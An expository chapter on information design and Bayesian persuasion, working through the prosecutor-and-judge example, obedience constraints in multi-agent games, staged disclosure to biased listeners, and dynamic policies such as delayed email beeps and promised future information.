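# Staged disclosure: what a designer can induce when later agents observe earlier compliance

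## Persuasion by disclosure and the basic obedience constraint

Information design is the branch of game theory that studies how far one party, the designer, can steer the behaviour of others, the agents, by choosing what they know. The designer cannot give orders, pay anyone, or change what an action is worth to whoever takes it. A regulator deciding how much of a bank's stress test to publish is in roughly this position, as is a health authority that knows more about an outbreak than the public it hopes to vaccinate. The agents know what the designer wants, take that into account, and do whatever suits them best. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, bring together two older subjects: the persuasion of a single listener by someone better informed, and the study of mediators who pass messages among many players without knowing anything the players do not.

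In staged disclosure, a designer releases information in several steps, and people who act late may learn what earlier people did. To see what the stages add, we first need to know what a designer can achieve with a single disclosure.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor who wants a conviction tries to persuade a single listener, a judge who wants the right verdict. The state, the unknown fact on which payoffs depend, is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Both sides start from the same prior, a 0.3 probability of guilt. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

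The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. Formally, he picks a signal, a rule that fixes how likely each finding is in each state, and the law obliges him to report whatever comes out. Without an investigation, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. With a perfect investigation, she convicts all the guilty and nobody else, which is 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate to 60 per cent with a less accurate investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent get that finding, so a judge who hears "guilty" faces even odds and convicts.

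She knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, so she isn't fooled, and each of her verdicts is the best she can reach with the information she has.

Sixty per cent is also the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve, because a rational listener's beliefs must average out to the prior. The probability of a finding times the probability of guilt given that finding is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the finding occurs. Adding these products over all possible findings therefore gives the probability of guilt, 0.3. If the judge convicts with probability q, her belief when she convicts is at least 0.5, so those cases contribute at least 0.5q to the average. Since 0.5q cannot exceed 0.3, q is at most 0.6. In the prosecutor's best design, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

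Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse: any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal. The designer's problem can therefore be solved with a graph. Plotted against the judge's belief, the prosecutor's payoff is 0 below one half and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that never falls below this step equals twice the belief up to one half and 1 afterwards. Its height at the prior is the prosecutor's expected payoff from the best signal, which here is 0.6.

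Two features of the solution hold well beyond courtrooms. When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor could have gotten any guilty defendant convicted. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because if she were any more confident of guilt, the prosecutor could have gotten a few more innocent defendants convicted. The second feature depends on her convicting when indifferent. With one listener that hardly matters, because the prosecutor could raise her belief in guilt slightly above 0.5 and lose almost no convictions. With several agents, it matters much more which equilibrium they settle on.

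The example also assumes that the prosecutor knows the judge's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption. It considers an experienced judge and a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, and looks for signals that perform well even under the worst prior.

### Why commitment matters

Everything above assumes commitment, meaning that the designer fixes the disclosure rule before learning the state and cannot depart from it. The prosecutor gets his 60 convictions only because he has committed to reporting the 40 findings that hurt him. If he could see the finding first and then announce whatever he liked, he would announce "guilty" every time. The judge would know this, so she would learn nothing from the announcement and would go back to acquitting everyone.

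Commitment is a strong assumption, and Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it at some length. Sometimes the law supplies the commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and drug companies must register the design of a trial before they enrol anyone. The assumption can also be relaxed somewhat. If the designer can withhold findings but not falsify them, and the listener knows which investigation took place, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as under full commitment. Even when those conditions fail, the committed designer's gain is an upper bound on what any form of communication could achieve, so results of this kind are best read as upper bounds unless there is a particular reason to think the designer is committed.

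### Several agents and the obedience inequality

With more than one agent, the order of events is much the same. The designer commits to a rule, nature draws the state, each agent receives a private or public message, and all the agents choose their actions at once. The revelation principle, a standard argument, shows that we don't need to consider every possible kind of message, because we can replace each one with a recommendation of the action the agent would have taken after receiving it. The agent may now know less, but following the recommendation is still best, because an action that was best after each of several messages is also best when the agent knows only that one of them would have been sent.

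The designer's choice then comes down to an outcome ν, a table of probabilities for every combination of state and actions. Two conditions restrict it. The first is consistency: the probabilities attached to each state must add up to the prior for that state. The second is obedience. Write θ for the state, aᵢ for the action recommended to agent i, a₋ᵢ for what everyone else does, and uᵢ for agent i's payoff. Then for every agent, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

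Σ ν(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all actions of the others.

The constraint adds up the agent's gain from following the recommendation instead of taking the alternative, weighting each situation by the probability that it occurs and the agent hears that recommendation. The total must not be negative. Dividing it by the overall probability of the recommendation would give the agent's expected gain on hearing it, but would not change the sign. The prosecutor's scheme just satisfies the constraint. It recommends "convict" to the agent when the defendant is guilty with joint probability 0.3, and when the defendant is innocent with joint probability 0.3, so the sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.

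The term a₋ᵢ means that the agent weighs the designer's advice assuming that all the others follow their own recommendations. Under this condition, which we call simultaneous obedience, each agent wants to comply if all the others comply.

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) shows that, when agents have no information of their own beyond the prior, an outcome can arise in some equilibrium, under some way of informing them, exactly when it satisfies consistency and obedience. These outcomes are called Bayes correlated equilibria. Both conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a designer can find the best such outcome by linear programming, without searching through possible messages.

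A small investment game in the survey by Bergemann and Morris illustrates the inequality. A firm loses 1 by investing in a bad state and gains 0.55 by investing in a good one. The two states are equally likely, and the government wants investment in both. With one firm, the government's best rule is to recommend investing always in the good state and 55 per cent of the time in the bad one. If there are two firms and each earns an extra 0.1 when both invest, the inequality loosens and the government can recommend investing in the bad state about 72 per cent of the time. It does best by giving both firms the same advice, since each firm's investment makes the other's more profitable. If each firm instead loses an extra 0.05 when both invest, the government does best by advising them privately. In the bad state it tells at most one firm to invest, choosing each with probability 50 per cent.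 With a shared recommendation, it could get each firm to invest in that state only about 48 per cent of the time.

Agents who already have information are harder to influence. Suppose the single firm has its own noisy signal of the state. If the signal is right 60 per cent of the time, the government loses nothing, because on that signal alone the firm would stay out whether the news was good or bad. Above roughly 65 per cent, a good signal is enough to make the firm invest without any disclosure, and the range of outcomes the government can bring about begins to shrink, even if the government can see the signal. At 100 per cent, the government has no influence. An agent who watches others act may also learn from them, so this limit remains when disclosure is staged.

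### When "all comply" is only one of the equilibria

The 2016 result shows that at least one equilibrium produces the desired outcome. This is usually called partial implementation. The same recommendations may also have other equilibria, some possibly very bad. Full implementation is stricter and requires every equilibrium to produce the desired outcome.

The gap is widest under complementarity, where an agent gains more from complying the more others comply. Economists call games with this property supermodular. Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, use a case with three agents and a single state, so that there is nothing about the state to reveal. Not complying is worth 0. Complying costs an agent 1 on balance and brings back 0.75 for each other agent who complies:

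| Other agents who comply | Gain from complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | +0.5 |

Suppose the designer recommends that all three agents comply. If each expects the other two to comply, each gains 0.5 by complying, so "all comply" is an equilibrium and simultaneous obedience holds strictly. "None comply" is also an equilibrium, because an agent who expects the other two to refuse would lose 1 by complying. There are no other pure-strategy equilibria, since a lone complier or either member of a complying pair would rather refuse. For an agent to be willing to comply, the expected number of others who comply must be at least 4/3.

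No message from the designer can remove the bad equilibrium while the three agents act simultaneously. The designer has no information about payoffs to disclose, and an agent who expects the others to ignore every message does best to ignore the messages too.

"None comply" is the smallest equilibrium here, the one in which the fewest agents comply. Games with complementarity always have a smallest equilibrium. It can be found by starting with nobody complying, letting every agent who strictly gains by complying switch, and repeating this given the earlier switches until no one else gains. With these payoffs, no agent gains by switching first, so nobody complies. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) studies a designer who expects agents to play the smallest equilibrium. Its exact test for which outcomes the designer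 can still induce is sequential obedience, a stronger condition than basic obedience.

A policy's welfare can depend on which equilibrium the agents play. Farhadi and Chli give a vaccination example with three agents and two equally likely states. A designer who checks only ordinary obedience would conclude that the best policy is always to recommend vaccination, for an expected welfare of 9. But under that policy it is also an equilibrium for nobody to vaccinate, which yields a welfare of 0.

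People may not end up in the worst equilibrium in practice. In the three-agent game, all three prefer the good equilibrium and would probably find it if they could talk for a minute. Pessimism is still reasonable in some settings. Morris and colleagues point to cases where people are in the habit of not acting, and abandon that habit only when no reasonable expectation about the others would support keeping it. A designer may also want a guarantee. With a single listener, the only issue is how ties are broken, which is why the prosecutor never had to worry about it.

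### Acting at once and acting in order

So far agents have acted simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without knowing what the others have done, even if they act at different times. If agents act in order and can see earlier actions, a strategy must specify what an agent will do after anything it might see, and early agents have to consider how later ones will react. Nash equilibrium is too permissive here because it requires only that strategies be best responses to one another. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Equilibrium Refinements* that many Nash equilibria of games played over time rest on threats that are not credible. For example, a shop threatens a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door. The rival believes the threat and stays away, so the shop never has to carry it out, although it would back down if the rival did open. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring the strategies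 to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every later part of the game that could stand as a game by itself, including parts that play never reaches. When everyone can see everything, one can find such strategies by working backwards from the last mover.

When payoffs depend on a state that nature set at the start and agents do not know, the only proper subgame may be the whole game, and subgame perfection then excludes nothing (Manea, *Game Theory*). Perfect Bayesian equilibrium addresses this by making beliefs part of the solution. In the version given by Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, beliefs must follow from the prior and the strategies by Bayes' rule when possible, and the strategies must form an equilibrium given those beliefs from every point onwards. Bayes' rule cannot be used after an action that has zero probability in equilibrium. In an example from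 Ohio State University's lecture notes, *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, someone receives a gift that neither a friend nor an enemy would offer in equilibrium. The rule then gives zero divided by zero, and the recipient may believe anything about who the giver is. An agent who sees a predecessor refuse, when the plan had everyone complying, may be in the same position.

Suppose the designer now approaches the same three agents, with gains of −1, −0.25 and +0.5, one at a time. Before deciding, each agent learns whether the earlier ones complied. What can the designer induce that it could not when all three acted at once, and which obedience condition must its recommendations meet?

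## One listener: when splitting disclosure into stages changes nothing

When the designer approaches the three agents one at a time, information arrives in stages and later agents see what earlier ones did. To study the effect of the stages alone, we keep only one agent. She receives one piece of information after another and acts once, at the end. If she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the designer gains nothing by splitting up the disclosure.

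### Why one signal can replace many

Suppose the prosecutor orders a forensic test, sees the result together with the judge, and then picks a second test in light of it. Write p(θ) for the prior probability of state θ, π₁(s₁|θ) for the probability that the first test gives finding s₁ in that state, and π₂(s₂|s₁, θ) for the probability that the second test then gives s₂. After the first finding, the judge's belief in θ is proportional to p(θ) × π₁(s₁|θ). She starts from that belief when the second finding comes in, so her final belief is proportional to

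p(θ) × π₁(s₁|θ) × π₂(s₂|s₁, θ).

Now let the prosecutor order a single test whose findings are pairs (s₁, s₂), with each pair occurring in state θ with probability π₁(s₁|θ) × π₂(s₂|s₁, θ). Bayes' rule leads to the same product. In each state, every final belief is as likely as before, so the judge reaches each verdict equally often and both sides get the same payoffs. If there are more stages, we merge the last two and repeat until one remains. Conversely, any single signal is a staged policy whose later stages reveal nothing, so staged and one-shot disclosure can achieve the same outcomes. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, credit the point to Kamenica and Gentzkow.

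In the prosecutor example, splitting the test into two stages doesn't change the number of convictions. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The first test clears 20 of the 70 innocent defendants, which raises the judge's probability of guilt for each of the rest to 30/80, or 0.375. The second test clears 20 more, leaving 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, so the probability rises to 0.5. The judge convicts all 60, as she did after the single test. The two tests wrongly flag 5/7 and 3/5 of the innocent defendants they examine, so together they flag 5/7 × 3/5 = 3/7 of all innocent defendants, the same share as the single test.

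The first result may even go against the prosecutor. Suppose it sorts the defendants into two groups of 50, one with 10 guilty and one with 20. He can then get 20 convictions from the first group and 40 from the second, for the same total of 60. He loses convictions only if the first test reveals too much. If it clears 50 innocent defendants, the judge convicts the remaining 50 with more confidence than she needs, and no later test can recover the other ten convictions.

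The prosecutor doesn't have to promise the second test in advance, either. Kobayashi (2026) points out in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that when the listener acts only at the end, it makes no difference whether the designer fixes the later experiments at the outset or chooses them after seeing the first result. The prosecutor must still report each test's result truthfully.

The proof assumes that the listener is Bayesian, that she acts only once, after the last disclosure, and that she hears nothing from anyone else. It also assumes that information is free and instant, and that the designer is committed to reporting the results. Finally, it assumes that the designer can run any test he likes. If the laboratory offered only the two tests above, running either one alone would leave the judge's belief below 0.5 and produce no convictions, while running both would produce 60.

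### Listeners who misread evidence

A listener who departs from Bayes' rule may react differently to the same evidence when it comes in pieces. Azrieli and Das and Kobayashi both use a framework due to De Clippel and Zhang. In it, a function D(p, q) gives the belief a listener holds when her prior was p and the correct Bayesian belief is q. A Bayesian has D(p, q) = q. A "conservative Bayesian" moves only part of the way, to αp + (1 − α)q, where α is between 0 and 1. When evidence comes in stages, she applies the distortion after every finding and takes the distorted belief as her next prior.

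In Azrieli and Das's version of the courtroom, 25 of 100 defendants are guilty and α is 0.5, so the judge moves only halfway from her prior of 0.25 to the Bayesian posterior. For her belief in guilt to reach the 0.5 she needs to convict, the Bayesian posterior after a finding must be 0.75. Such a finding can cover the 25 guilty defendants and about eight innocent ones, so she convicts one third of defendants, whereas a Bayesian judge would convict half.

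The first test has shown that all the other defendants are innocent, but the judge still thinks each of them guilty with probability 0.125, so the prosecutor can try again. Suppose the next test flags every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in 49. A positive result would move a Bayesian from 0.125 to 0.875. The judge moves halfway, to 0.5, and convicts. The test flags one in 49 of the remaining defendants, all of them innocent, which raises the overall conviction rate from 33.3 to about 34.7 per cent. Using two milder tests in a row instead, the first flagging one innocent defendant in seven and the second about one in five of those, would raise the rate to about 35.3 per cent.

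The overall conviction rate cannot exceed 62.5 per cent, however many tests the prosecutor runs. If the defendant is innocent, the judge's average belief in guilt cannot end up above the 0.25 it started from, so her belief can reach 0.5 in at most half of such cases. Even if every guilty defendant is convicted, the rate is therefore at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5. Azrieli and Das do not find the best sequence of tests. They explain that it is hard to find because two orders of the same findings can leave the listener with different beliefs, so the graphical method for a single signal no longer applies.

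Their general theorem covers every case with two actions and a designer who always prefers the same one. It assumes that the listener never rules a state out completely and that repeating a finding often enough convinces her of it. Then staging helps in all such cases exactly when the bias never pushes every possible belief to the same side of the prior. If it did, one signal might persuade her every time, and staging would add nothing. A designer who wants exactly what the listener wants can also gain from staging, by repeating a true result until she believes it strongly enough to act on it.

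Kobayashi shows that, under some regularity conditions, timing is irrelevant whatever the payoffs exactly when the listener's bias is divisible, meaning that she reaches the same belief whether she processes two signals together or one after the other. Grether's rule, a common model of biased updating, raises the prior odds to a power α and the strength of the new evidence to a power β. It is divisible only when α = 1. In that case the designer gains nothing from splitting disclosure into stages, even if the listener badly overrates or underrates every piece of evidence.

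When α is below 1, the judge neglects base rates, and the prosecutor can gain from a first stage that contains no information. With the original 30 guilty defendants in 100, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, or 0.43, but the judge takes the square root and reasons as if they were 0.65. With a single test, the prosecutor can then flag 65 per cent of the innocent defendants and get about 76 convictions. If he first presents an empty report, the judge moves to odds of 0.65. When the real test arrives, she takes the square root again, which gives 0.81, and he gets about 87 convictions. With enough empty reports, the conviction rate approaches 100 per cent.

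This is hard to believe of a real judge, and Kobayashi concedes that such outcomes look unnatural and may call for a limit on the number of stages or a different rule. The effect depends on when the listener applies her bias. Azrieli and Das note that staging is useless again if she updates correctly along the way and distorts only her final belief. Both models also assume that the listener treats her previous belief as a sufficient summary of what she has already seen, but Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Sarnoff in which many subjects did not.

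### News from elsewhere

Outside information makes timing matter even for a perfect Bayesian who acts only at the end. Suppose a witness comes forward before the verdict and correctly identifies 80 per cent of the guilty defendants and 80 per cent of the innocent ones. The witness then accuses 24 guilty and 14 innocent defendants, and clears 6 guilty and 56 innocent ones. If the prosecutor waits for the witness before disclosing, the judge convicts all 38 accused defendants without further evidence, and a suitable test of those cleared yields another 12 convictions, for a total of 50. If the prosecutor has to disclose first, he can get only about 43. His best plan then uses one finding strong enough to convict even a defendant the witness clears, and a weaker one that leads to conviction only if the witness accuses the defendant.

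Waiting is less attractive when the listener can decide early. In *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study a designer who wants a listener to accept an offer before a deadline. In their example, the designer is a lawyer whose firm must make her partner within a fixed number of years or let her go. She influences how revealing her cases are, but her record in court also provides outside news, which she does not control. In each period the designer runs an experiment, and the listener accepts, rejects or waits for the next piece of outside news. Both discount the future, and neither can commit to later decisions.

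As the deadline approaches, the listener needs less confidence in the offer to accept it, because she has less to learn by waiting. This gives the designer a reason to keep her uncertain and persuade her later. But good news in the meantime may make her more confident than she needs to be, which wastes persuasive power just as the prosecutor's overshooting did. If outside news can prove only that the offer is good, this risk outweighs the benefit of waiting, and the designer discloses enough in the first period for an immediate decision. If it can prove only that the offer is bad, the designer sometimes holds back, but only if the players are patient, the news is of intermediate accuracy and the deadline is not too distant. Extending the deadline can therefore lead to an earlier decision. For some parameter values, the designer holds back when there are two or three periods but discloses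 at once when there are four or more.

Because of these shifts, more outside news does not always help the listener. It helps as long as the designer's approach stays the same, but hurts if it leads the designer to hold back. Outside news can also help the designer, although in the witness example it cut convictions from 60 to 50. Bizzotto and Vigier find that more informative news can make a designer better off if she cannot commit to what she will disclose later, because it can resolve a conflict between her present and future interests.

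### Attention and time

Under the prosecutor's optimal one-shot test, the judge gains nothing by listening. If she acquits everyone, she is right about 70 of 100 defendants. If she follows the test, she is right about all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions, also 70 in total. She may as well listen if doing so is no burden, but if it is any burden, she does better to acquit everyone without listening.

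Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020) model this problem in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*. Evidence arrives gradually, each moment of it takes effort from both sides, the designer cannot commit to future experiments, and the listener can end the conversation at any time by acting. The designer could run a series of small tests, each of which either proves the bad state or raises the listener's belief slightly, until the belief reaches the threshold. These tests would produce the same final beliefs as the one-shot optimum if the listener stayed to the end, but the listener would leave before then.

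A more informative plan can keep the judge listening. If the prosecutor continues until her belief reaches 0.55, convictions fall to about 55, but she judges about 75 or 76 defendants in 100 correctly, and that improvement can be worth her time. When costs are low, the target only needs to be slightly above the threshold. The prosecutor would prefer to stop at 0.5, but Che and colleagues show that he may continue even without commitment. If the judge expects more evidence, she responds to a pause at 0.5 by waiting for him to resume, so he gains nothing by pausing.

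Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. However small the listening cost, there is an equilibrium in which the listener expects nothing worth hearing and acts at once. The designer would use any remaining moment to try for a quick jump to the bare threshold, which is not worth waiting for. As the cost approaches zero, there are also equilibria close to the designer's one-shot optimum, to full disclosure, and to everything in between. So without commitment, even a tiny listening cost makes the one-shot result only one of many possible outcomes.

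Slow evidence also has an effect when the listener never leaves. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) limits how fast the designer can produce information, and the listener chooses an action in every period according to her current belief. The designer's payoff never exceeds the one-shot benchmark and approaches it as the limit loosens. In one example, a risky action gives the designer 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and gives the listener 1 and −2, so the listener takes it once her belief in the good state reaches 2/3. The designer can then stop and collect an expected payoff of 1 per period indefinitely, or continue, which could raise her expected payoff towards 2 or lead the listener to drop the action early, leaving the designer with 0. The designer continues if evidence accumulates fast and stops if it accumulates slowly, so slowness reduces how much the listener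 ever learns.

In Urgun and Whitmeyer's *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2026), the designer can blur a stream of evidence and decide when to end it. Delay hurts her more and more as time passes, so she wants the process to be both short and predictable in length. They find that she does best to show everything and persuade only by choosing when to stop. For any given distribution of final beliefs, full transparency takes the least time on average, and a suitable stopping rule also makes the duration as predictable as possible.

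This result holds only if the public never learns faster than it would have by watching the raw evidence. Otherwise the designer can stay silent until a set date, then quickly reveal only whether the record favours the good state on balance. This pools strong records with middling ones, and it can beat every transparent policy if the penalty for delay is steep soon after that date.

### Tests the listener does not see

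Commitment can fail even if the prosecutor never invents a result, because he may run tests privately and show only the ones he likes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a designer who can hide results but not falsify them. The number of experiments she can run is random, and the listener doesn't know it. Some equilibrium still gives the designer the full-commitment payoff, provided she can always run at least one experiment and the listener has a suitable way to punish unexpected disclosures. Such a punishment always exists when the designer's preferences do not depend on the state.

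Their example is a product that is good with probability 0.5, which the listener adopts if she is at least 75 per cent sure it is good. With commitment, the best single test always passes a good product and passes a bad one a third of the time, so the listener adopts with probability 2/3. Now suppose that after each test there is an even chance that the designer can run another. The designer repeats a stricter test, which passes a bad product only a fifth of the time, and shows one pass if she gets any. Across all attempts, a bad product gets at least one pass with probability 1/3. A listener who sees a pass, knowing it may be the best of many results, is therefore exactly 75 per cent sure the product is good. Other equilibria may be worse for the designer. Arieli and Stewart also report that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, using a stricter notion of equilibrium in a related model, identify conditions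 under which the designer cannot reach the full-commitment payoff.

### Several designers taking turns

"Sequential persuasion" also refers to games in which several designers address the same listener one after another, as in work by Li and Norman and by Wu. A Bayesian listener's final beliefs could still have come from one combined signal, but no single party chooses that signal. Each designer must anticipate what later ones will add, and the main question is how the designers' rivalry and order affect what the listener learns. Here there is only one designer, and when several people move in order, they are the agents who must decide whether to comply.

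## Promised information as a reward for complying

So far the listener has acted once, after the last disclosure, so only her final belief mattered. But most people who receive information over time also act over time. A worker decides minute by minute whether to keep working, and an investor decides each morning whether to invest. What the designer discloses today then limits what it can disclose tomorrow. If the listener looks ahead, what she expects to learn tomorrow can also change what she does today, so the designer can reward her with information. We start with a listener who does not look ahead and faces a state that changes over time.

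### Delaying the warning

In the example that gives Ely's *Beeps* (2016) its title, a worker stops to check her email when her probability that a message has arrived exceeds a threshold p*. Emails arrive at random at an average rate λ. Her employer wants her to work for as long as possible before she checks. He has committed to a rule, which she knows, for when her computer beeps.

Without news, her belief μ that an email is waiting drifts upwards. In a short time dt an email arrives with probability λdt, which changes the state only if none has arrived before, so μ rises at the rate λ(1 − μ). If the inbox starts empty, her belief after time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and it reaches p* at t* = −ln(1 − p*)/λ. With one email an hour on average and a threshold p* of 0.5, that takes about 42 minutes.

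If the computer never beeps, she works for 42 minutes. If it beeps at every email, silence means the inbox is empty, so she works until the first email comes, after 60 minutes on average. The employer could also let each email trigger a beep with probability z, so that silence makes an empty inbox more likely but doesn't prove it. Ely calculates that the expected working time is then [1 − (1 − p*)^(z/(1−z))]/(λz). In our example, this is longest when z is about 0.8, at 70 minutes.

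The employer does much better by reporting every email 42 minutes late. During the first 42 minutes the worker cannot hear a beep, and she keeps working because her belief that an email has arrived is still below 0.5. After that, if she has heard no beep, she knows that the inbox was empty 42 minutes ago. The probability that an email has arrived since then is exactly 0.5, so she still keeps working. She stops 42 minutes after the first email arrives.

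| Beep policy | Average time worked |
|---|---|
| Never | 42 minutes |
| At each email, with probability 0.8 | 70 minutes |
| At every email, at once | 60 minutes |
| At every email, 42 minutes late | 102 minutes |

To show that no other policy beats the delayed beep, Ely sets up a dynamic programme in which the worker's belief plays the part of the state. Divide time into short periods. Let u(ν) be 1 if she works at belief ν and 0 if she doesn't, let f(ν) be the belief to which ν drifts by the next period, and let δ be the employer's discount factor. His best average payoff V, as a function of her belief, then satisfies

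V = cav[(1 − δ)u + δ(V∘f)].

The bracket adds a belief's value to him now and its value after the belief has drifted. The operator "cav" gives the lowest concave curve that never falls below this sum, as in the prosecutor's problem. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for V leads to the solution.

In the solution, the employer says nothing while the worker's belief is below p*, since she is already working and a beep could only stop her. Above p*, he splits her belief between p* and 1. When her belief has drifted from p* to a slightly higher μ, he therefore beeps with probability (μ − p*)/(1 − p*). This equals the probability that an email arrives in one period, which is also how often the delayed beeps come. From the time her belief first reaches p*, an employer with discount rate r expects a payoff of 1/(r + λ), the same as he would get from immediate beeps starting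 with an empty inbox. With the delay, he also gets the first 42 minutes of work.

If the state can switch back, the designer also has to get the listener working again after a beep. When her belief would rise above p* in the long run under silence, he does this by sending an all-clear. He always sends it after a switch back, and sometimes sends it when there hasn't been one, just often enough that she resumes work at belief p*. With other payoffs, the designer should always disclose everything if his payoff is a convex function of the listener's belief, and disclose nothing if it is concave.

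### When taking the most now is also best later

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, study an adviser who earns a fee each time an investor invests. They call a policy greedy if it maximizes each period's payoff while disclosing as little as possible. The delayed beep is greedy in this sense. Horner and Skrzypacz note in a survey that the email problem is formally a case of the investment problem.

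With two states, the greedy policy is optimal from any starting belief, however patient the adviser is. If the investor is already willing to invest, the adviser loses nothing by keeping quiet, because he can disclose the same information tomorrow. If she isn't, he must disclose some information to earn today's fee, and the theorem shows that with two states the fee justifies disclosing it.

With three states, the adviser may have several ways to earn today's fee, and the one that earns the most today may reduce what he can earn tomorrow. Suppose investing gains 1 in state A, loses 1 in state B and loses 2 in state C. Overnight, A and C change places and B stays the same. Of 100 possible cases, 20 start in A, 40 in B and 40 in C. The greedy adviser recommends investing in the 20 A cases and 20 of the B cases. The next day all 40 of these are bad, and the investor knows this because she remembers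 yesterday's advice. The other 60 cases now include 40 good ones, more than enough to persuade her to invest in all 60, for a two-day total of 100 investments. If the adviser instead combines the A cases with 10 of the C cases, he gets only 30 investments on the first day. But each group then contains some good cases the next day, so he can get 75 more, for a total of 105.

Renault and colleagues give their own counterexample, but they also find a class of problems with any number of states where the greedy policy is optimal from most natural starting points. In that class, the state changes only when a random shock occurs, and every shock draws the new state from the same distribution. They expect the policy to do well in many other cases.

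If the state starts from its long-run distribution, the listener's belief would never change without news. On any date, her possible beliefs must average to that distribution, so the designer cannot expect more than the one-shot optimum. It may get less, because its earlier disclosures still affect her beliefs. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves the stronger result that, from this start, the designer's best average payoff never rises as it becomes more patient. The proof uses a listener who occasionally forgets everything she has heard, which frees the designer from its earlier disclosures. A longer time between these lapses corresponds to a more patient designer.

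The result depends on the state's starting distribution. Lehrer and Shaiderman had earlier found other starting distributions from which the payoff does not fall with patience. If the state keeps moving among all its values without settling into a cycle, the starting distribution does not affect the payoff in the limit as δ approaches 1. Shaiderman shows that the payoff then approaches its limit faster than (1 − δ)^α for every α below 1.

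### Complying now in order to learn later

If the listener is short-sighted and the environment is stable, the designer has no reason to prefer a long relationship to a series of one-shot interactions. The designer has a reason to prefer one when the listener is far-sighted, because she may put up with silence or bad advice today if she expects useful information later.

*Dynamic Information Design* (Farhadi and Teneketzis, 2020) puts such a listener in a position close to the email worker's. She must detect when a system breaks down, and she loses 1 for a false alarm and c for each period of delay after the breakdown. The designer sees the system's state and wants the alarm as late as possible. The designer's best policy is to say nothing until a certain date, send a partly random message on that date, and tell the truth from then on.

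Suppose the system starts out working, breaks with probability 0.05 in each period and never recovers, with c = 0.1 and a distant final date. A listener who expects no information sounds the alarm after 8 periods, when waiting another period would raise the expected loss from delay by more than it would lower the risk of a false alarm. If the designer always tells the truth, the listener sounds the alarm as soon as the system breaks, after 20 periods on average. If the designer promises to say nothing for 21 periods and then tell the truth, the listener is still willing to wait, because learning the truth then will save her from a false alarm. The average time to the alarm rises to about 28 periods.

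The trade-off is easiest to write down when nature draws a new state each period, independently of earlier states. Li and Lin (2025) study this setting in *Learning to Design Information*. They show that a committed designer need only consider policies that recommend an action each period as long as the listener has followed every earlier recommendation, and tell her nothing more once she has disobeyed. Silence is the harshest punishment available because she can ignore any message, so no message can leave her worse off than silence would.

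Let v(a) be the payoff the listener expects in the current period t from the recommended action a, given that she has heard the recommendation, and v(a′) her payoff from some alternative. Let V₀ be what she can expect in a period without any information, and Vₛ what she expects in a later period s if she keeps complying. She multiplies payoffs by a factor γ for each period she has to wait for them. She complies if, for every alternative a′,

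v(a′) − v(a) ≤ γ(Vₜ₊₁ − V₀) + γ²(Vₜ₊₂ − V₀) + …,

where the sum runs to the final period. The left side is the cost of complying now, and the right side is the value of the information she would lose by refusing. This is the one-listener version of obedience at every history: someone who has complied so far must want to comply again. In the final period the right side is zero, and we are back to the ordinary obedience constraint.

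Li and Lin illustrate the gain with three states that have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The listener gets 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The designer gets 1 from action 1, 0.5 from action 2 and nothing from action 3, whatever the state. If the listener knows only the probabilities, she picks action 3 and is right half the time.

In a single period, the designer does best to recommend action 1 in state 1, action 2 in state 2, and, in state 3, action 1 with probability 0.4 and action 2 with probability 0.6. This gives the designer a payoff of 0.7 and the listener 0.5, so the listener gains nothing from the information.

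Now suppose there are two periods and the listener cares about both equally. In the first period the designer always recommends action 1, which gives the designer a payoff of 1 and the listener only 0.2. In the second period the designer gives much better advice, which raises the listener's payoff to 0.8 and lowers the designer's to 0.55. The listener gives up 0.3 in the first period and gets it back in the second, so she is just willing to comply throughout. The designer's average payoff is 0.775.

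The designer's best payoff over many periods, which Li and Lin call the dynamic benchmark, is never lower than the static benchmark of repeating the one-shot optimum, because the designer can always repeat that optimum. How much more the designer can earn depends on the listener's patience. In this example, the designer gains nothing extra when γ is below about 0.5. With γ = 0.7 and twenty periods, its payoff averages about 0.728, and it alternates between exploiting the listener and compensating her, because she discounts distant rewards too heavily to wait long for them.

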